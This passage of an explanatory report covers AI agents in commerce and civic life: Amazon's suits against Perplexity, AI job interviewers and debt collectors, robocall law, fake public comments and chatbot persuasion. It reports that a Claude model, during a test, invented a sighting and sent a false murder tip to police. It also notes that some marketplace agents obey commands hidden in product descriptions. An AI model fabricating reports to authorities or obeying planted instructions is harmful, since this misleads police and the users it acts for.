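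Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon said this broke its terms of service and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. In March 2026 a district court found that the customer's consent was probably not enough without Amazon's, and it temporarily banned the assistant from the store.

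The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the ban on hold and overturned it on 4 August. It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". But the court confined its decision to the facts it had so far and set no general rule for AI agents, as Retail Insight Network notes. Amazon asked for a rehearing, and the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

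On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely on contract law instead of the law against hacking. According to the notice that Muse users saw, unauthorised agents violate conditions that Amazon's customers have agreed to, so a customer who sends an agent anyway may be the one breaking a contract.

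In late September, Perplexity had won on the hacking claim for the time being, the rest of the case was still open, and Amazon was keeping another company's agent out without waiting for a court ruling.

### Should shops have to admit agents?

Van Loo, a law professor, argues in *Consumer Agents* that businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers to stop tools that would help their customers. One example is Block Party, an app that let Twitter users block everybody who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. The app shut down after Twitter ended its free access to data. Van Loo traces the problem to the 1930s, when American legislators strengthened unions for workers and set duties for investors' advisers but gave consumers no comparable helper. Consumer law instead tries to stop sellers' tricks, such as fees that appear only at checkout, one at a time. An agent could add up the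 final price at every shop, even for purchases too small to justify paying a person to do it.

Van Loo wants the law to remove barriers to such agents and, in some markets, to require large companies to share data with them. California's 2018 privacy law already gives consumers a right to their data in a form other software can read. Van Loo would also impose duties of loyalty on some agents, because people may trust them too much or be unable to judge their work, a concern for which Project Deal provides evidence.

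Amazon has some good reasons to object. In its request for a rehearing, quoted by MLex (2026), it warned of "rogue actions and unintended consequences" from agents inside secure systems. An agent logged in to a customer's account could do real damage by following a command hidden in a product description, and the Magentic Marketplace results show that some models do follow such commands. Amazon also says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said before the block that Muse can't see passwords.

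Shahidi and colleagues note that outside agents use a platform's listings without paying to produce or secure them, which could lead platforms to invest less. (One of the researchers, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon.) Agents' page views are also worthless to advertisers, and eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's complaint that it has to filter them out before it can bill advertisers.

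Perplexity thinks Amazon's real motive is advertising. It said AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", in a statement quoted by Shepparton News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. SiliconANGLE (2025) also suggests that the dispute may be mainly about tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue. This would help explain why Amazon blocks outside agents while Robinhood invites them, since a broker gets paid when an agent trades, but a shop that sells advertising loses money when nobody looks at the page.

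Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Amazon already sells to these customers and delivers to their homes. A closer parallel is asking a friend to log in and place an order, which few shops would try to prevent. Unlike a friend, though, an agent can shop for a million people at once and send screenshots of their accounts to a company's servers.

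Shops could meet the security objections without excluding every outside agent. A shop could require agents to identify themselves, limit how many pages they load and ask the customer to confirm each payment. It could also charge for access, as Cloudflare's customers can. At present, though, an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so its developer has a reason to disguise it as an ordinary shopper. Developers would have more reason to be open about their agents if shops had to admit those that met published conditions.

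## AI callers in job interviews and debt collection

People may care a great deal whether a phone call comes from a person or a machine, and they can hang up if it's a machine. Two large field experiments compared AI callers with people doing the same job. The AI did better at interviewing job applicants and worse at getting borrowers to pay late debts.

### An experiment with 70,000 job applications

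Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. It received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and assigned the 67,056 eligible ones at random:

- 13,557 went to a human recruiter.
- 40,103 went to "Anna", a voice agent built on a language model.
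- 13,396 came with a choice between the two.

Anna and the recruiters followed the same interview guide, which listed up to 14 topics and left room for follow-up questions. Anna began each call by saying that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Applicants then took a standardised test of their English and analytical skills, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test before deciding whether to offer a job.

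| Share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

In relative terms, the AI group had 12% more offers, 18% more starts and 17% more people in work after a month. Of those who started, about 82% stayed for the month in both groups. The AI therefore didn't find people who stayed longer, but it did find more people who turned up. In the revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. This would have surprised the company's own recruiters, 61% of whom expected AI interviews to be of lower quality. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company.)

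### What a uniform interview adds

One possible reason for the result is that the AI covered more topics. In the transcripts, the median AI interview covered nine topics and the median human interview covered five. A recruiter on the thirtieth call of the day might forget to ask about night shifts and then hire somebody who can't work them. When 131 recruiters each skip different questions, their notes on applicants are also hard to compare.

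Human recruiters probably cut some interviews short on purpose. They were much more likely than the AI callers to end an interview early because the applicant failed a basic requirement, such as living close enough to the office. That saves time but reduces the number of topics covered.

Applicants also had more back-and-forth with the AI than with human interviewers, and asked fewer questions of their own. In interviews conducted by humans, more back-and-forth goes with a higher chance of an offer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, warns that an interview can reward a style of communication that has nothing to do with the job. This is less of a concern for customer service, where the job is talking to people, than it would be for accounting.

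Another possible reason, which has little to do with AI, is that people judge a conversation differently when they weren't in it. Recruiters who conducted an interview also scored it, but the recruiters who scored the AI interviews hadn't taken part in them. They gave the AI interviews slightly higher scores (2.01 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.90), but relied less on those scores and more on the language test when making offers. To test this explanation, the company would have needed a fourth group, in which one recruiter did the interview and another scored it.

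About 7% of the AI's interviews broke down for technical reasons, and in another 5% the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI. The AI also didn't make hiring faster. Among successful remote applicants, the median wait for an interview fell from 0.51 days to 0.32, but the wait between interview and offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7 as the recruiters' reviews became the slow step.

Of the applicants who chose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% picked the AI, perhaps because it could call at any time, including immediately. They scored a little lower on the tests than those who picked a person, so a company that offers the choice shouldn't assume that the two groups are equally strong. In a follow-up survey, which only 14% of those invited completed, applicants found the AI less natural but were about as willing to recommend the company to a friend. Of those interviewed by the AI,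 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person.

### Calls to late borrowers

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online lender that used both AI and human debt collectors. Its AI callers were much simpler than Anna. They recognised speech, sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script, in a voice borrowers could easily tell was synthetic.

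Every month the lender randomly selected a tenth of its larger debts from borrowers who were late for the second time. From the second day after the due date, people handled half of these debts and the AI handled the other half. People took over the AI's half on the sixth day. Choi and colleagues measured repayments as a share of the overdue amount, discounting them at 24% a year so that later repayments counted for less.

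| Days after the due date | How far the AI group lagged (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 0.7 |

Human callers quickly recovered most of the difference, but the AI group never fully caught up. Borrowers in that group were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth if the loan ran that long. Four days of AI calls apparently still affected how people treated the lender a year later.

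A second comparison shows what happens when people don't take over. The lender left almost all debts with up to 300 yuan (about $42) of principal to the AI permanently, while people took over larger ones by day 6. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so a sudden jump in repayments at the threshold should come from the change of caller. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The AI lagged by 9 points after a month and by about 5 after a year. The long-run gap was only about 2 points among borrowers with good credit scores, who may have needed only a reminder, which a machine can deliver as well as a person.

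### Promises to a machine

On the first day of calling, human callers rang each borrower 29% more often than the AI did. To remove the effect of these extra calls, Choi and colleagues looked at only the first call that each borrower answered in the randomised experiment. The average AI call lasted 28 seconds and the average human call lasted 47. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but they were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI they would pay and 18 percentage points less likely to pay that day.

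The promises borrowers did make to the AI also seemed less binding. Borrowers who made a promise to a person were 25 percentage points more likely to pay by the end of the day than those who spoke to a person without promising. With the AI, the difference was only 13 points, even though the AI counted only promises to pay the same day, while human callers also accepted promises for the next day.

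Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine, as some laboratory studies have found. The repayment data are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. Borrowers chose whether to promise, so those who promised a human may have differed from those who promised the AI. A skilled human caller might also help borrowers work out how to find the money, which would make the promise easier to keep even if it felt no more binding.

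The data test several other explanations more directly:

- **Pressure through family and colleagues.** Human callers sometimes rang a borrower's emergency contacts. From April 2022 the lender stopped all such calls before day 5, and the AI still lagged by 9.4 points through day 4.
- **Longer gaps between calls.** Human callers who waited longer between calls collected less. Applying the same relationship to the AI accounts for about 1.7 points of its 8.8-point shortfall on day 2.
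- **Any bad start does lasting damage.** Borrowers whom the lender first called at a weekend, or through an inexperienced employee, also paid less at first. Those gaps mostly disappeared, usually within days.

A weakness of the last test is that even the inexperienced employees were far better than the AI. A person who collected as little as the AI in the first week might have done just as much lasting harm.

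### Why interviews went well and collection didn't

Job applicants want something from the call, while borrowers would rather not be called. The interviewer's task is also easier to specify. It is to get answers to a known list of questions, so asking all of them every time does much of the job, and nobody has to feel bound by anything. A debt collector who states every fact correctly may still not get paid, because the borrower already knows about the debt and has to decide to give up the money.

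Another possible explanation is that Anna was better technology. The lender's records offer some evidence, because it upgraded its AI five times and randomly assigned debts to the old and new versions while both were running. The fourth version collected 3 points more over the first five days than the first version. But human callers then collected less from the borrowers who remained, so the total hardly changed. Better speech recognition did not fix the problem, although none of these versions was nearly as good as a current voice model.

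Borrowers may also react to simply knowing that the caller is a machine. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers sold loan renewals as effectively as proficient human salespeople. When the call began with a disclosure that the caller was an AI, the success rate fell by 80%. The AI was just as capable in both cases, so people's distrust alone can remove most of the benefit of deploying it.

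Yet all of Anna's calls began with the same kind of disclosure, and few applicants objected. Applicants have more to lose by hanging up than customers on a sales call do, since they may miss out on a job. Disclosure is therefore likely to hurt deployers most when they need the other person more than that person needs them. A lender could separate the effects of task, technology and trust with a test that neither experiment ran, in which a current voice model calls late borrowers and opens a randomly chosen share of the calls with a disclosure.

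### What a call costs at 2026 prices

OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) prices a model that can talk on the telephone at 5 cents a minute. The text model that does the reasoning behind the conversation costs extra. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, it adds 2 cents to a 90-second conversation. If other calls use the text model at the same rate, an AI call costs about 6.3 cents a minute, before phone-line charges.

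Jabarian and Henkel put the cost of a human interview in a low-wage country at $2.48, including overheads. The Chinese lender paid its callers about 16 cents in fixed salary per minute of conversation early in the process. This gives the following costs, with each caller's own average or median length for a call:

| | Job interview | Debt-collection call |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the AI's call | 9.6 minutes | 28 seconds |
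| Cost with a person | $2.48 | $0.13 |
| Cost with an AI | $0.61 | $0.03 |
| Saving | $1.87 | $0.10 |

If a human recruiter repeats the 12% of AI interviews that break down or that applicants refuse, the average cost of an AI interview rises to 91 cents and the saving falls to $1.57 per interview. A company with a $10,000 set-up cost would earn it back after about 6,400 interviews.

How much worse could the AI interviewer be and still pay? That depends on what a new employee is worth to the recruitment company. With human interviewers, 5.63 of every 100 applicants started work. Treating each application as one interview, the AI breaks even when

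lost starts per interview × value of a start = $1.57

If each job start is worth $300 to the company, the AI could produce 9% fewer starts than a person, or about 5.1 per 100 interviews, and still break even. If each is worth $1,000, it could produce only 3% fewer. In fact it produced 18% more, so the company got cheaper interviews and better results. The main risk to the saving is the time recruiters spend reviewing interviews they didn't conduct, since roughly ten extra minutes per applicant would cancel it.

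Debt collection leaves less room for an AI caller to underperform, because the calls are short and the sums at stake are larger. Human callers reached each borrower about once a day, so four days of their calls cost about 50 cents, compared with 8 cents for the AI. Human callers also earned a bonus of about 0.5% of what they collected, or about 40 cents on the lender's average overdue payment of $160. The AI therefore saves at most about 83 cents per borrower, or 0.5% of the payment, so the lender could accept a permanent shortfall of half a percentage point in the amount collected. The actual shortfall was 0.7 points, or $1.12, before counting the later payments that borrowers missed.

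On these figures, the AI pays only when the overdue payment is below about $100. Choi and colleagues reached a similar result using the lender's own costs: the AI roughly matched people on small debts but did worse when the researchers gave larger debts more weight. They left out the cost of recruiting, training and managing more than 2,000 callers, and including it would favour the AI. To do better, the AI would have to collect more, since its calls already cost almost nothing and cheaper voice models would barely help.

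### Consent and damages in the United States

A company that wanted to copy either experiment in the United States would have to comply with robocall law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial.

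According to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024), the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) bans AI calls to home telephones without the recipient's prior express consent, with certain exceptions, and places similar restrictions on calls to mobile numbers. Telemarketing calls need written consent, as Inside Global Tech (2024) explains, and the rules still apply when a live person on the line controls the artificial voice.

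As the law firm Wiley Rein points out, the FCC's ruling on robocalls puts AI-generated voices under the same rules as other artificial voices, so a company can still use them to call people who have agreed. The headline of the press release from the FCC (2024) overstates the ruling by calling AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal.

The Act lets the person called sue for $500 per unlawful call, and a court can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly. The FCC and state attorneys general can also take action, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The deployer therefore risks $500 on each call made without valid consent. At savings of 10 cents per debt-collection call and $1.57 per interview, one successful $500 claim cancels the savings from 5,000 calls or about 320 interviews.

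An AI caller can also repeat one mistake across thousands of calls. If somebody loads the wrong list of numbers and the system makes 10,000 calls without consent before anyone notices, the company could owe $5 million. A person who dials by hand and speaks in their own voice doesn't need this consent, though other rules such as do-not-call lists may apply. The law therefore narrows the AI's cost advantage over people without requiring it to do the job better.

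An employer can ask for consent to AI calls on the application form, and a lender can ask for it in the loan agreement. A firm that sells windows to strangers has no such opportunity, although a low cost per call matters most to this kind of caller because nearly everybody says no.

The ruling became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act when people sue under it. A company could now argue in court that a conversational AI voice isn't "artificial", although the ordinary meaning of the word makes that argument hard to win.

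### The imitation Biden calls

The best-known case of an AI voice on the telephone began on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters received a call that sounded like President Joe Biden and encouraged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind the calls.

Kramer wrote the script, hired an acquaintance to clone Biden's voice and chose a local political figure's number to appear on the caller ID, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Another company passed the calls to Lingo Telecom, which transmitted them. The FCC still treated Kramer as the person who initiated the calls, because its test is how deeply someone was involved rather than who physically placed them. Under that test, anyone who deploys a calling agent would find it hard to blame the software or the phone company.

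The consequences varied a great deal:

| Who | Proceeding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | FCC | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
| Lingo Telecom | FCC | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
| Steve Kramer | New Hampshire criminal court | Acquitted on all charges, June 2025 |

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined Kramer under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, for displaying a false number. The ruling on AI voices came 18 days after the calls and was not a basis for the fine. WBUR (2024) reported that the FCC had originally sought $2 million from Lingo. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) covers the jury's verdict, which shows that a deployer can admit to such a scheme and still avoid a criminal conviction.

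A person planned the calls and every voter heard the same message, so they weren't the work of a digital agent. An agent could hold a different conversation with each voter, and it would only need to sound like a person, not like anyone famous.

That matters because people still cooperate more with a human voice than with a machine's, as the lender's borrowers showed. Choi and colleagues expect that people may soon be unable to tell the two apart on the telephone. People may then assume that every caller is an AI and cooperate less with all of them. Human debt collectors would get fewer promises to pay, and patients might hang up on a nurse before hearing their test results. Part of the harm from AI calls that sound human would therefore fall on callers who have never used AI. Damages of $500 per call give companies with assets a reason to ask for consent first, but they do little to deter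 callers whom nobody can trace.

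## Letters to regulators and legislators

The calls imitating Biden targeted voters, but a campaign can also write directly to the officials who make the decisions. In the United States, a federal agency generally has to publish a draft of a rule change and accept comments from anyone. Legislators also receive unsolicited letters.

An official who receives 1,000 letters against a landfill learns something from their number as well as their arguments. Writing a letter takes time that an unconcerned person wouldn't spend, so each one is evidence that somebody cared. Economists call such evidence a costly signal. An agent can write the same letter for a few cents, which helps anyone who wants to appear to have wide support but makes the letters less informative to the official.

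### How a cheap letter loses its meaning

Suppose a town of 10,000 people is considering a landfill and a new bus timetable, and that 1,000 residents strongly object to the landfill and 50 to the timetable. Everyone else mildly dislikes both plans and would spend at most 50 cents' worth of effort on a letter. Letters take the same amount of effort as in the earlier example, which is most when a person writes them, less when a person only checks an agent's draft, and least when nobody checks.

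| Cost of a letter | Letters against the landfill | Letters against the timetable | Cost of faking 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 1,000 | 50 | $10,000 |
| $1.05 | 1,000 | 50 | $1,050 |
| $0.05 | 10,000 | 10,000 | $50 |

The number of letters shows the council which plan residents object to more strongly only while a letter costs more than a mild objector is willing to spend. At 5 cents, mild objectors write too, and the council gets the same number of letters about each plan, even though every letter comes from a real resident who does object. A company that wants to block the landfill can also send letters from 1,000 invented objectors for $50.

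Fake letters also make honest ones less persuasive. Suppose half of all plans before a council are harmful, and that 90% of harmful plans and 10% of harmless ones attract 1,000 letters. A plan that gets 1,000 letters then has a 90% chance of being harmful. If somebody fakes 1,000 letters against a random half of all plans, that chance falls to 63%. If somebody fakes them against every plan, it falls to 50%, the same as if the council had received no letters. Whoever sends the fakes therefore harms residents who wrote their own letters, and also takes up the time of officials, who face the same congestion as employers do when job applications take little effort to send.

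### The 2017 net neutrality comments

In 2017 the FCC asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021).

An industry group called Broadband for America paid for more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. It spent $4.2 million on outside firms, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021), or about 49 cents per comment. In a statement quoted by WBFO (2021), Attorney General Letitia James said marketing companies had lured people to websites with freebies, taken their identities and made up their responses. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud,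 according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021).

Fake comments also supported the other side. One 19-year-old college student apparently submitted 7.7 million of them, according to GovTech's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. Each extra comment must have cost the student almost nothing.

The fake public comments of 2017 came five years before ChatGPT, so faking comments on a huge scale doesn't require a language model. But those fakes were easy to spot because so many used the same words. The political scientist Sarah Kreps points out in Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* that a language model can make every message unique. AI has therefore mainly made fakes easier to disguise.

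The fake comments sent to the FCC in 2017 are weak evidence that fakes change decisions. The FCC did repeal its net neutrality rules, but its chairman already supported the repeal, so the broadband industry may have bought little more than an appearance of public support.

### An experiment on state legislators

Kreps and Douglas Kriner, both at Cornell University, tested whether legislators' offices would answer letters written by a machine. According to their article for Brookings, an American think tank, students wrote left- and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, the leading language model in 2020, on these letters and had it write hundreds more. They then emailed a random mix of human and machine letters to state legislators across the country. The Intermountain's *Probably needs to be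 a law* (2023) gives the totals as 32,398 messages and 7,132 legislators, an average of about 4.5 each.

The reply rate for the machine's letters was only about 2 percentage points lower than for the students'. There was no difference on three of the six topics, and the gap on the other three averaged about 4 points if each topic accounted for a similar number of letters.

All of the letters, including those the students wrote, came from fictitious constituents. The experiment therefore tested whether the text looked human, and the offices could seldom have checked who sent it. A reply suggests that someone on the staff took the writer for a constituent. It doesn't show that the legislator read the letter, let alone changed position, because an assistant can send a standard answer in seconds. To measure influence, researchers would have to vary how many letters each legislator gets before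 a vote and see whether the votes change, which would mean interfering with real laws.

GPT-3 is also long obsolete, and current models write much better letters. That would probably narrow the gap, but staff now know that such letters exist and may distrust all of them. Kreps and Kriner warn in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that the balance of messages for and against a policy may become severely misleading. If legislators respond by ignoring their mail, they would lose a source of information, and their constituents one of the few easy ways to reach them.

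### The air quality vote in Southern California

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of the Los Angeles area, rejected a plan it had worked on for nearly two years. The plan would have put fees on gas water heaters and furnaces to encourage people to buy electric ones. KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026) says the regulator had received more than 20,000 public comments, many of them AI-generated. The *Los Angeles Times* found that they came from a campaign run through CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered platform for "grassroots advocacy".

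The regulator's staff contacted a sample of the supposed writers. At least three said they hadn't written the message and knew nothing about it, according to CleanTechnica (2026). But too few people answered for the staff to reach a firm conclusion, GovTech reports. The number of false signatures could therefore be anywhere from a handful to thousands.

Planning Magazine says the emails swayed the board. The vote was 7–5, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie. The 20,000 emails quite plausibly influenced somebody, but nobody has shown that they did. A board member could have opposed the fees because of the cost to households, and the regulator's spokeswoman would not comment on whether the campaign had influenced the decision.

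The regulator had estimated that the rules would prevent 2,490 early deaths and bring $25.43 billion in health benefits over several decades, according to *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards* by Earthjustice, an environmental group that supported the rules. If the campaign made rejection one percentage point more likely, the expected loss of health benefits was about $254 million, before subtracting what households saved by avoiding the fees. Whoever paid for the emails bears almost none of that loss, which falls mostly on people who had nothing to do with the campaign.

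In February 2026, campaigners asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. They didn't know who had funded the campaign. CleanTechnica also mentions similar allegations against CiviClick in disputes over gas infrastructure in North Carolina. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports a wave of seemingly fake messages against renewable energy in Ohio.

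### Ninety thousand bots in a British consultation

A British case gives a better idea of how far fake responses can distort a count. In October 2023 the UK health department held a consultation on smoking and youth vaping, which included plans to restrict disposable vapes. The department received 118,756 responses and classed 90,835 of them as coming from bots. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) announced a study of the episode that Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published in October 2026.

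*How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a *Mirror* report that 79.6% of valid responses supported the plans for disposable vapes. Almost all the bot responses opposed them. If every genuine respondent answered the question, counting the bot responses would have cut support to about 19%. The department excluded the bot responses, and the ban went ahead.

A simple script could have produced these responses, though newspapers called them AI bots. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the 90,835 answered only three questions, and none contained free text. An agent that varied the questions it answered and added a paragraph about a corner shop in Leeds would have been much harder to detect. Although the fakes were crude, nobody has identified the sender, and Maani and Gilmore couldn't independently check how the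 department had identified the responses as fake.

### Real supporters and invented ones

Officials have more reason to worry about who stands behind a letter than about who wrote the sentences.

| How the letter came about | What the official can learn from it |
|---|---|
| A resident explains a problem to a chatbot, corrects the draft and signs it | What the resident thinks, perhaps more clearly than before |
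| A campaign's software writes the letter and a resident approves it with a click | The resident agrees, but perhaps only mildly |
| A firm signs for a real person who has never seen the letter | Nothing about that person's opinion |
| A program invents the person as well | Nothing about anybody's opinion |

A resident who approves the text of a letter is using a tool, whereas a firm that sends the letter without asking is using an agent to act in the name of someone who never agreed to it. The dispute over the Los Angeles emails is largely about how many of them fit each description, which can't be determined from the text alone.

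There is a good argument for making honest letters easier to write. Whether people write to a regulator or legislator depends on their free time, education and confidence, as well as on how much they care. A retired lawyer can easily object to a new rule, while a cleaner with two jobs and limited English may not object at all, even if the rule affects the cleaner far more. A chatbot can help both take part by drafting their letters.

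Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles disputes with banks and lenders, had risen fivefold by September 2026. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, attributes this to ordinary people using AI, not to bad actors. Many of them may previously have put up with a wrong charge because complaining was too much trouble. Such a complaint is useful however little effort it took, because it contains something the bureau can check, such as a $35 fee on a certain date. The value of a letter that only states opposition to a rule depends much more on the effort behind it.

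### A murder tip that nobody ordered

Some letters to the authorities have no supporter, real or invented. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its developer, Anthropic, disclosed this in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

Anthropic's Claude model was taking an automated test in which it had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic hadn't ruled out submitting forms. One page described a killing and asked for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone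 matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description. It asked the police to get in touch, left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

Anthropic found the tip in its records on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. Most accounts say it told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, while Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The police hadn't known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic considers this and the other cases in its report to have had minimal real-world impact, but it has switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring works.

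If the spam filter had missed the tip, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist. The police had almost no way to trace the tip. Only Anthropic's logs connected it to the model, and the public knows about the case because Anthropic kept those logs, searched them and published what it found. A small company that runs the same model without keeping logs might never learn that its agent had done the same.

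Nobody gained from this message, so changing the deployer's incentive to lie would not have prevented it. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Requiring a person to approve every form an agent sends to a public authority would probably have stopped it, and the approval would have taken about a minute.

### Checking who signed

A regulator could require people to prove their identity before they comment. That would have stopped most of the fakes in the 2017 and British consultations. It would also discourage some of the people who write because letters are cheap, as well as employees who want to report on their own industry. Police have an even stronger reason to accept anonymous messages, because witnesses to a murder may fear for their lives. Identity checks also wouldn't make the number of letters a good measure of concern again.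 In the example of the landfill and the bus timetable, all 10,000 people who sent a 5-cent letter were real.

A cheaper option is to contact a random sample of the people named as signatories, as the staff in Los Angeles did. If a tenth of the signatures are false, 50 replies have a 99.5% chance of including at least one denial. If one in a hundred is false, about 300 replies are needed for a 95% chance. This works when a firm has misused the names of real people, provided those people are as likely to reply as the real signatories. A low response rate is hard to interpret, because invented people never reply and many real people don't either.

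### Penalties for false signatures

Penalizing anyone who signs another person's name to a letter without permission does not require detecting AI. A resident who uses a chatbot to write their own letter faces no penalty, but a firm that makes up a resident's opinion does, even if a person typed every word.

New York fined companies over the fake net neutrality comments in 2021 and 2023. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticized the second penalty as far too small. If a marketing firm earns 49 cents per fake comment, has negligible costs and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, faking comments stops being profitable only when the penalty exceeds $4.90 per comment. For 8.5 million comments, that is nearly $42 million.

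Even that would mainly deter the contractor. If the client is liable only when it knew about the fraud, it has a reason not to ask how the comments are made. Making the client responsible for keeping proof of each signer's consent would raise its share of the loss, *k*. But it would not deter a sender whom nobody can find, as in the British case.

### Weighing arguments instead of counting letters

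If officials ignored the number of letters, nobody would gain from faking 20,000 copies of the same argument. US federal agencies already have considerable freedom to ignore the count. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) point out that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, doesn't require agencies to consider the volume of comments. Both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, and they say large totals can hide the few comments with information that would improve a rule.

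The totals haven't even been reliable. Until September 2026, Regulations.gov, the federal comment website, let anyone who attached a file to a comment state how many people it represented. The site accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the real figure was just over 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed this option on 4 September.

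Judging letters by their arguments is also vulnerable to agents, which can write 20,000 different arguments and back them with studies that don't exist. Somebody has to check these, and an agency that dismisses them too quickly may miss a good argument. Agencies could use AI to sort them, but former federal officials warn that courts may overturn decisions made with its help, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

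Elected politicians also have a legitimate reason to care how many people object, but letters were always a poor way to find out. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents measures opinion to within about 3 percentage points and can also measure how strongly people feel. Because the pollster picks the participants, a campaign can't add thousands of invented ones, although it can still try to change real people's minds before the poll.

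## Chatbots that change political opinions

Most political advertising barely changes how people vote. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect at less than one percentage point. A volunteer who talks with voters may do better but can hold only one conversation at a time, while an AI chatbot can hold thousands. Experiments since 2025 have measured how much a chatbot can change the views of people who have agreed to talk to it. Campaigns will probably find it harder to get voters to start the conversation.

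### Conversations on 707 issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest of these experiments. The 76,977 participants, all British adults, first rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement. Each then exchanged 2 to 10 messages with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured the effect of the conversation as the difference between these final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

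Conversations lasting about nine minutes had an average effect of 9.4 points. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

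Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made a model more persuasive:

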